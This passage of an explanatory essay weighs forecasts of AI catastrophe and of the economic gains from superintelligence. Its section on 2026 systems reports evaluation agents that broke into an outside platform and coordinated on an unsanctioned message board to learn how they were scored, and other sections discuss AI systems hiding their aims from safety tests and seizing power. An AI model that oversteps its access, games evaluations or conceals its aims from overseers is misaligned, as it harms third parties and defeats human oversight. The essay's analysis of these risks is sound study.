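The second row is the most relevant to deciding whether to build superintelligence. An overall forecast includes scenarios where progress is slow and nobody builds it, which makes the project look safer than it would be if it succeeded. The difference between the rows is only a rough guide to how much danger rapid progress adds, because scenarios with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as fiercer competition between countries.

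The forecasters expected more danger from rapid progress mainly because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

The chance of existential catastrophe could be higher or lower than these figures. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and it could permanently lose control of its future without mass deaths. This question doesn't cover the second possibility, which is a large part of what people fear from superintelligence.

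Some newer forecasts come from AI systems. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research popularised superforecasting. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They also estimate the chances of much smaller losses, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and these estimates can be checked within a few years. If small AI disasters are more common than the system predicted, that will be some reason to raise the estimates for large ones, although the causes may differ.

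Harford doubts that even an accurate estimate would help much. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a board that knew the chance of catastrophe was exactly 7% would still not know whether to spend its safety budget on security against thieves or on preventing the AI from deceiving its developers. But the board could use that number to calculate an expected utility, so Harford's point matters less when the choice is simply whether to go ahead.

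### Why trained forecasters disagreed with AI experts

The longest-running attempt to explain the disagreement began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, according to a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For extinction, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Individual answers on extinction ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

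The organisers set up the tournament to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and they rewarded participants for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds. Some sceptics argued that killing everyone would be impractical, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from hunting them all down. That is a good reason to consider extinction less likely than mass death, but it doesn't rule out a future in which scattered survivors have no say.

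In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Each side came to understand the other's arguments, but neither changed its estimate much. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

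The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years through extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could become that powerful, and about how strong an argument has to be to outweigh humanity's long record of surviving new technologies. To find better test questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* (2024). They produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers ought to shift opinions about the risk.

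By the time 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four measures of that progress. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

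Across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy was almost unrelated to their view of long-term risk. This gives little reason to conclude that the experts are also right about catastrophe. The results on the AI questions do weaken any low estimate that depended on slow progress, but they don't test what would happen once very capable systems existed.

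Since then, the forecasters have largely caught up on the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. In the 2026 panel, superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The two groups now disagree little about whether AI will be powerful or do serious harm. It is harder to say how likely serious harm is to become irreversible, and the 2023 study suggests that no single event before 2030 is likely to settle that question.

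### Multiplying the steps

An analyst can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by listing everything that would have to happen first, estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the risk of AI systems taking power from humanity by 2070.

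| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
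| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six steps | about 5% |

Readers can see from the table which judgements matter, and critics can replace the ones they dispute. The more useful figure for an investor is the probability of catastrophe if the project succeeds. To estimate it, an investor can set the first two steps to 100%, which raises the total from 5% to about 10%.

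Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and reviewers who used the same steps reached quite different totals, as *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* notes. Estimates in the published reviews ranged from far below 1% to above 75%. Splitting the question into steps made it easier to see where people disagreed but did not reduce the disagreement much.

A common error is to treat a single chain as the whole risk. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses several other routes, including a small group of people using superintelligence to seize control, and new weapons that AI helps to invent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds a slow route in which people hand over more and more decisions until they have no realistic way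 to take them back. If all these other routes together had a 4% chance, independent of Carlsmith's 5%, the total risk would be about 9%.

The other standard error is treating steps as independent. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But the developer might use the same AI model to write the code, review it and monitor the results. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw in that model defeats all three safeguards, the chance of total failure is about 5%, fifty times as high, even though each safeguard still fails 10% of the time. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about such shared weaknesses in institutions that rely on the same models and infrastructure.

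A related problem is that long chains can make almost any event look unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so someone who instinctively avoids giving any step more than 80% can lower the total just by describing the event in more detail. The remedy is to estimate each step's probability assuming all the earlier ones have happened. By the fifth step of Carlsmith's chain, for example, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to stop them. That should make people less confident that humans would regain control, but it would also put the whole world on alert, so the probability could move either way.

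### Near-certainty and its critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think each step toward catastrophe is almost certain, so they see little need to multiply the steps' probabilities. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not design their goals directly. A system can learn to behave well in training while acquiring aims its makers did not want. A superintelligence could pursue almost any such aims more effectively with resources that humans need, and humans would lose a conflict over those resources. Developers could not learn from the failure, because nobody would be left to try again. They think there are far more ways for this to end in catastrophe than in survival if developers use anything like today's methods.

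Each part has some support, but the conclusion needs all of them to hold with high probability. The most contested part is the step from imperfect goals to fatal ones. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people have aims evolution didn't "intend", and take this as evidence that training for one thing produces a mind that wants another. Critics reply that developers can inspect, test and retrain a model many times before they rely on it, which evolution could not do with humans. These checks help only if a model that passes them still behaves well once it is much more capable.

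In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden contest. They argue that a technology's effects depend on how fast organisations adopt it, which usually takes decades even after an invention works. In their view, companies and regulators would therefore have time to find and correct failures. They also argue that intelligence alone would not give an AI system power over the world, and that companies and regulators could limit what systems have access to even if nobody solved the problem of giving them the right goals.

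Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued, in a 2024 essay, that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They say that no past case is similar enough to base an estimate on, and that AI has no theory that could produce one, as there is for asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which they think does not deserve the authority that a number gives it. A Bayesian would reply that a government that ignores the numbers still has to permit or forbid the project. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that work reasonably well whichever forecast is right, much like the robust plans in the previous section.

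The probability of catastrophe depends mainly on whether people can learn from failures they survive. If dangerous behaviour appears first in weaker systems and the fixes carry over to stronger ones, AI could become safer as aviation did. If the fixes stop working once a system can outwit its overseers, experience with weaker systems could leave people overconfident. Barrett and colleagues used the book's argument as a hard test of their method for checking what decision-makers understand. They found that they could apply the method, but that an argument about something this uncertain has to rest largely on theory, whereas less uncertainty might allow direct measurement.

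### What the systems of 2026 have done

The behavior of AI systems has also begun to provide evidence about the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

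This makes it more likely that a system with an ordinary goal will cross boundaries to reach it, and that many copies of a model can coordinate when their developers expect them to work separately. Both ideas are important to the argument that AI could seek power without being hostile to people. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models also gained access to outsiders' systems during evaluations, so the problem is less likely to be limited to one company.

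The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems seek lasting control. The agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, which is more like cheating on an exam, and a system with long-term plans might have avoided such a conspicuous attack. People also noticed the attack, investigated it and kept control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Two events since the spring make it harder to believe that companies and governments will never restrict a profitable AI system. Anthropic at first voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and on 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export-control rules. Both restrictions applied to systems that were still under human control, so they don't show that a restriction would work against a system trying to evade it.

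Suppose the break-ins persuade someone to raise the fourth step in Carlsmith's chain, harmful power-seeking, from 65% to 90%. This is a generous increase, because the incidents caused nothing like the $1 trillion of damage that the step requires. The overall risk then rises from about 5% to 7%, or from 10% to 14% for someone who takes the first two steps as given. The result still depends on how likely power-seeking is to become permanent and worldwide, which no incident so far has tested.

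Good behaviour in safety tests is also hard to interpret, because a dangerous system that recognised the tests and hid its aims would pass them too. The better systems become at concealment, the less passing distinguishes safe systems from dangerous ones. For today's models, passing is still some evidence of safety, because investigators regularly catch them misbehaving. Nobody knows how long that will remain true, so the pass rate of current models does not directly give the probability that a superintelligence would be safe.

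### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Suppose that a developer nevertheless produces a careful argument that its system is almost certainly safe. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that the probability an argument gives is only the probability if the argument is sound. The total risk also has to include the chance that it contains a false assumption, a bad model or an arithmetical mistake:

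P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 5%, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion would barely change the total. Independent checks that cut the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it to roughly 1 in 20,000.

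The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies a 99% risk if it is sound, and a reader gives it a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is again 5%. The total risk is then about 71%. If the reader raises the chance of a flaw to 60%, the total is still about 43%. Someone can therefore reject the book's near-certainty and still have to treat its argument as a reason for great caution.

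The weak point of the correction is the 5% used for the risk if the best argument has failed. In the first example, the total is nearly proportional to this figure. People usually have to take it from surveys or general impressions, both of which have problems.

Physicists on the atomic bomb project faced a similar decision. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that the fire could not spread because the hot gas would radiate energy faster than the reactions released it. Most of his colleagues accepted this, and the project tested the first bomb in July 1945.

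Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a 1946 report. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that energy losses exceeded energy gains. But they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

Another American calculation about nuclear fusion went badly wrong eight years later. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected the lithium-7 in its fuel to contribute almost nothing to the explosion. But the lithium-7 reacted strongly, and the bomb released about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

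Superintelligence has no established equivalent of Bethe's energy-balance calculation. Sienicki and Sienicki express the danger as the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that the formula doesn't give the probability of an existential outcome.

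## Why the gains from a transformative technology are hard to foresee

In the earlier example of a government deciding on a superintelligence project, the answer depended on the size of the gain as well as the chance of catastrophe. Such a gain is hard to estimate even after an invention works. In the 1870s the telegraph company Western Union turned down a chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000, as the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg recounts in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. Bell himself had titled the patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". People have trouble predicting what a technology will lead to, how long that will take and who will profit, and superintelligence adds further difficulties.

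### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. The parts of history that depend on new knowledge are therefore unpredictable.

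Much of the hoped-for value of superintelligence depends on new knowledge. A researcher who could describe a future cancer drug in enough detail to work out its price could start making it now. Popper thought that neither people nor calculating machines could foresee all their own discoveries, so a superintelligence couldn't either.

The best objection is that people can forecast totals and trends without knowing the discoveries behind them, just as an insurer can forecast the number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The new forecast held for decades, although it depended on manufacturing methods nobody had yet invented. Nelson (1959) argued that demand and cost explain much of the difference in how fast technologies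 progress, even though individual inventions are highly uncertain.

AI has trends of this kind too. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. An investor can extrapolate this trend without knowing what next year's algorithms will be. This is compatible with Popper's view, since he accepted that economists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

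But trends can break. US output per hour of work grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Someone who applied the earlier rate to those later 18 years would have predicted a rise of 83%, but the actual rise was 24%. A trend in what a technology can do is also a poor basis for predicting its economic value. Moore's forecast did not show how much money people would make from search engines. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a detailed list of future benefits, but a weaker one to distrust a forecast that gives a broad range for economic growth.

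### Uses that depend on other inventions

Rosenberg observed that a new technology usually arrives in a primitive form, and that its value depends on later improvements and on other inventions that people can combine it with. Some of those inventions may not exist yet, and nobody knows when or whether they will. Even someone who perfectly understood a technology that already exists would therefore struggle to say what it was worth.

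One of his examples is the laser. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, at first did not want to patent it because light waves had never mattered to telephones. They were right about the telephones of the time, since the optical fibre of the early 1960s was too crude to carry calls. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic, which used laser light, carried 40,000 in 1988, and cables that companies were laying in the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

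The computer's success similarly depended on the transistor. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, was more than 100 feet long and used 18,000 unreliable vacuum tubes. Before 1950 most experts thought that a few computers would satisfy the whole world's demand, and Rosenberg thinks this was a fair judgement of machines like ENIAC. When Bell Labs announced the transistor, the *New York Times* covered it in a regular column of radio news and suggested that it might improve hearing aids. To foresee the market for computers, a forecaster would have had to realise that transistors would replace vacuum tubes.

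Rosenberg prefers to call this "ignorance" rather than uncertainty, because decision-makers do not have even a slightly informative probability distribution for the outcomes. They also do not know how the unknowns are related. He therefore sees little reason to expect anyone to find a single best investment plan.

Rosenberg also raises a good objection to his own argument. A valuable invention makes people search for whatever it lacks, so an investor can bet that the missing pieces will arrive without knowing what they are. Cheap electricity set off such a search in the 1880s. It quickly produced an electrochemical industry, which made aluminium, but the electric motor took much longer to develop. An investor who correctly predicted the search could still have been wrong by decades about its results. AI might shorten the wait by doing some of the searching itself, and Carollo and colleagues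 think it is already speeding up research. It would have less effect on work that is slow for other reasons, such as building power stations or running clinical trials.

Another weakness is that Rosenberg's evidence is anecdotal, as he admits. He deliberately chose innovations that became important, which is partly why most of his forecasters were too pessimistic. Among technologies that failed, many forecasts would have been too optimistic. He mentions one such failure, the supersonic airliner Concorde, which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers billions of dollars. His cases show that forecasts can miss by a very large factor, but they give no reason to assume that AI will beat expectations.

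### Decades of delay

Even a correct forecast of a technology's eventual value can be wrong about when that value arrives. The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of this in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Motors were driving some factory machinery by the mid-1880s. Yet the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* puts their share of the mechanical power in American factories at less than 5% in 1900. By 1929, the share was about 78%, according to Devine (1983).

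The economic gains came late and then quickly. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. That adds up to at most 35%. It then rose by 76% in the decade after 1919.

David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory, where one large engine turned long shafts that drove all the machines. Owners whose factories still worked had little reason to scrap them. Many added electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which saved some energy but left the rest of the factory unchanged. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and alter one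 department without stopping the others. This usually required a new factory, and firms built many in the 1920s, when electricity had become cheaper and investment conditions were good.

David and Wright attribute the productivity gains only partly to the motor. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. Wages rose mainly because mass immigration from Europe ended, first because of the world war and then because of two immigration acts. Even a forecaster in 1890 who understood motors perfectly would have had to foresee these events to predict the gains.

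Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. In a *New York Times* book review on 12 July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Standup Economist, *Solow's computer age quote a definitive citation*). American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and Solow later told an interviewer that computers had become visible in the statistics.

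Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) offer a general explanation for such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve*. To benefit from a general purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, firms must redesign their work, train people and develop new products. This takes labour and money, but official statistics mostly do not count the results as investment. Measured productivity is therefore lower than actual productivity at first and higher later, which gives the curve its J shape.

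Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It moves ten of them to reorganising the business around AI, so output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%, although those ten are building something valuable. Later all 100 return to production and make 120 units a day. Measured productivity is now a third higher than at its low point, and part of that rise is a return on work the statistics never recorded.

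Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for hidden investment of this kind, mostly in software, US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They infer the hidden investment from stock prices, treating part of a firm's market value beyond its recorded assets as unrecorded assets. The method works only if the market values firms roughly correctly, because in a bubble it would count overvaluation as productive capital.

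A bigger problem with using the J-curve to make decisions is that a technology that will eventually raise productivity can look the same at the bottom of the curve as one that never will. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that productivity growth may instead be weak because the promise of the new technology is unfounded. Historians know that the dip during electrification was temporary because they can see that productivity growth later picked up.

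*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, provides some direct evidence of a dip for AI. It uses Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021, before most of them could have used tools like ChatGPT. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A typical step up in AI use lowered productivity by only 1.33% on average, but the estimated loss was about 44% for plants whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had staff with AI skills. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster than other firms. McElheran and colleagues think most of the loss was real and not a statistical error, because they found unfinished goods piling up and older plants abandoning management methods that had worked. A firm can therefore go bankrupt during the dip even if AI eventually makes its industry richer.

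AI could spread faster than electricity because it reaches people through computers they already own. So far its economic effects have been uneven. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found only small effects on the economy as a whole. They also found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

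The length of the delay matters greatly to an investor. A payoff of $100 billion in 10 years is worth about $51 billion now to an investor who discounts the future at 7% a year. If the same payoff takes 40 years, it is worth less than $7 billion. A government that discounts at 2% would value the two payoffs at $82 billion and $45 billion, so a project with a long delay can be a bad investment for a company but still worthwhile for a country.

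### Gains that go to other people

A technology can also enrich society without enriching the people who paid for it. Competitors copy an innovation, patents expire and prices fall, so customers get most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the US between 1948 and 2001. On his figures, they kept about 7% at first, and their extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year. At that rate, their share would fall to 2.3% after five years and 0.75% after ten.

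Nordhaus measured profit beyond the ordinary return on capital, so his result does not mean that innovators lost money. It is also an average over a whole economy, and some companies keep far more of the gains. The developer of a superintelligence might be one of them if few rivals could afford the computing power to catch up. But Carollo and colleagues report that models anyone can download are improving quickly and seem to be gaining market share, which would reduce how much of the gains the developer keeps.

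The best objection is that a small share of an enormous gain is still enormous. The economist Anton Korinek has estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the cognitive work humans do, could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world. Mowshowitz quotes this range on his blog, thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Even at the low end, 2.2% of that gain would be $27.5 trillion, about 18 times Anthropic's value at its IPO price. But the top of the range is about 57 times the bottom, so no single share price could fit both estimates.

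Investors can also lose money just by paying too much. British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and the summer of 1845, as people rushed to fund new lines, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Someone who put £100 into typical shares in 1843 would have had about £67 in 1850, before dividends. Meanwhile the length of railway open to traffic roughly tripled, and passengers and factories could use the new lines despite the shareholders' losses.

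The profits from a new technology may go to companies other than those that pioneered it. Rosenberg recounts that the American firms RCA and Ampex pioneered the video cassette recorder but gave up long before they had a product fit for ordinary homes. The Japanese firms Matsushita and Sony then made thousands of small improvements to the recorder's design and manufacture, and it became one of Japan's largest exports. An investor in 1970 who correctly predicted the success of home video could still have bought shares in the wrong companies.

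### Forecasting something more capable than the forecaster

To predict every move a chess grandmaster will make, a person would have to play as well as the grandmaster. For the same reason, people cannot work out in detail what a superintelligence would invent, or which of today's industries its inventions would make worthless.

A chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. Similarly, an investor might reasonably expect a superintelligence to find cheaper ways of producing energy without knowing what they are. But the chess prediction depends on knowing that the grandmaster wants to win and that both players will follow the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers might not know what a superintelligence was aiming at. Even an investor who is sure of its abilities still has to judge whether it would use them to benefit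 the people who funded it.

Investors may also struggle to predict "what role money will play in a post-AGI world", according to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For that reason, a notice on OpenAI's web page about its structure advised them to view any investment in OpenAI Global, LLC, its for-profit subsidiary, "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI added that investors could lose everything they put in and that the company might never make a profit. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the donation line was also in the subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that sets out its owners' rights.

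The notice no longer describes what OpenAI's investors own. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that, under the old structure, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI completed a reorganisation in October 2025, which its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone*. The business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and its shareholders' returns are uncapped. A stake in OpenAI now looks much more like an ordinary investment, but it is still unclear what money would be for after superintelligence.

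A share is a claim on future profits, and it is useful only if courts enforce the claim and the money buys something its owner would otherwise lack. Superintelligence could undermine both conditions. A government might nationalise the company or tax away most of its profits. If the gains were so large and widely shared that everyone could live well, extra money would make little difference to anyone. After an existential catastrophe, shares would probably be worth nothing.

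The main objection is that some things, such as land, energy and political influence, would stay scarce however capable AI became. If machines did most of the work and wages fell, income from investments could matter more than it does now. Shares in AI companies would then be most useful in a future where AI made its owners rich but most other people didn't share in the gains. To value the shares, an investor has to consider how likely that future is, which can't be learned from a forecast of the company's profits.

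### When a few outcomes hold most of the value

Payoffs are skewed when a few rare outcomes account for most of the total value. Most attempts at innovation fail, as Rosenberg notes, but a handful produce technologies like the telephone or the computer. The average of past results can then be badly misleading.

Suppose each attempt at a transformative technology costs $1 billion. It has a 90% chance of returning $0.5 billion, a 9% chance of returning $3 billion and a 1% chance of returning $200 billion. The expected return, in billions of dollars, is

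0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.72,

and $2 billion of that comes from the 1% chance.

An analyst who does not know these probabilities looks up the results of 20 past attempts. There is an 82% chance that none produced the $200 billion success. The average return would then be about $0.73 billion, and the analyst would conclude that such projects lose money. If one of the 20 did succeed on that scale, the average would be about $10.7 billion, roughly four times the true average of $2.72 billion. Few sets of 20 attempts would give an average close to the true one.

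The analyst also cannot use the records to tell a good bet from a poor one. In the table below, when the chance of the largest success changes, the chance of the $0.5 billion result changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Chance of a $200 billion success | Expected return | Chance that 20 attempts include no such success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $1.12 billion | 96% |
| 1% | $2.72 billion | 82% |
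| 2% | $4.72 billion | 67% |

The expected return in the bottom row is more than four times that in the top row, but in every row the most likely record is 20 attempts without a large success. With a 1% chance of success, the analyst would need more than 5,000 attempts for the average return to fall within 10% of its true value about two times in three. History has far fewer transformative technologies than that. David and Wright discuss a list of general purpose technologies from the waterwheel to the internet, and doubt that all of them were separate revolutions.

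Skewed payoffs are a weak reason for optimism, because anyone can make a project look attractive by assuming a large enough success. If the analyst changed the $200 billion to $2 trillion, the expected return would rise to $20.72 billion without any new evidence. Losses can be skewed too, and a lack of past disasters is as weak a guide to future losses as a lack of past great successes is to future gains.

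An investor can partly deal with the problem by making many small bets. Someone who backed 100 independent attempts like the one above would have a 63% chance of at least one $200 billion success, which would pay for all the failures. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence cannot spread its risk this way, because a single catastrophe could leave nobody to benefit from the other attempts.

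## What forecasts and market prices say about the payoff from AI

Forecasts of past technologies were often wrong by decades or by very large factors, but anyone deciding whether to fund AI still has to estimate the gains. They can use economists' growth forecasts or try to infer an estimate from share and bond prices. The forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to a world economy growing 30% a year. Market prices reflect the beliefs of people with money at stake, but several quite different beliefs can explain the same price.

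### Why growth forecasts differ so much

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treated the economy as a collection of tasks and used a result called Hulten's theorem, which for small improvements gives

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use in just under a quarter of those, or about 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-service staff suggested labour savings of about 27%, which comes to roughly 15% of total costs, since firms also pay for equipment and buildings. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade.

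The result depends heavily on the two inputs. If AI could profitably help with half of all tasks and halve their cost, the formula would give 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year, though it is less accurate for changes that large. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early tools, and AI systems now write much of their own developers' code, so both inputs are probably too low. He also left out any large effect AI might have on the pace of scientific discovery.

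Models of explosive growth start from that effect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, review several of them, including one in which output becomes infinite in a finite time. The idea can be seen in a simple equation for how fast a society's stock of ideas, A, grows:

growth rate of A = θ × R × A^(φ − 1)

Here R is research effort, θ is a constant, and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. When humans do the research, R can grow only as fast as the number of researchers, which limits growth. Suppose AI does all the research and society spends a fixed share of its output on computing power for it. If output is proportional to A, then R is too, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^φ.

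Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on φ. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year. If φ is 0.5, the rate rises to 2.8% when the stock of ideas doubles and 4% when it doubles again, and the stock becomes infinite after 100 years. This couldn't happen in a real economy, so the model must fail at some point before then. If φ is −0.5, because good ideas get harder to find, the first doubling lowers the growth rate to 1.4%.

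Even with a favourable φ, slow tasks can limit how fast research goes. If AI did 90% of research work instantly but the other 10%, such as clinical trials, took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast. The large gap between Acemoglu's forecast and the explosive ones therefore comes mainly from different assumptions about whether AI can take over research and whether tasks that still need people or time become a bottleneck.

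Other forecasts fall in between. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* cites studies, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that estimate the gain at roughly 1.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. In its own extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. In a 2023 survey of European economists that Chow and colleagues describe, 64% said AI would raise global growth to 4–6% a year over the next decade, though many of them commented that they expected a smaller rise. The other 36% expected no change.

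Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate growth from what companies are spending. They reason that the largest technology firms would risk bankruptcy if their profits did not grow along with their investment, so the spending shows how productive the firms expect AI to be. To justify the investment planned up to 2027, productivity in the AI sector has to rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. They then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two further years. Depending on whether those jumps happen, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030.

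| Forecast | Size of the gain |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.7% higher after ten years |
| Studies that Anthropic cites | 1.5 points a year, or about 16% after ten years |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | GDP 32% higher by 2030 |
| Wachter and Wachter | 5 to 58 points of extra GDP growth by 2030 |
| Explosive growth at 30% a year | An economy about 14 times as large after ten years |

Wachter and Wachter's method uses a few companies' spending to forecast the whole economy, so it works only if those companies' managers are right about future profits. Britain's railway builders also expected large profits and were wrong. A firm may also invest because it fears losing its existing business to a rival. In that case, its spending shows that it expects AI to matter, but not that it expects the investment to earn much.

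### What companies have committed, and two forecasts from 2025

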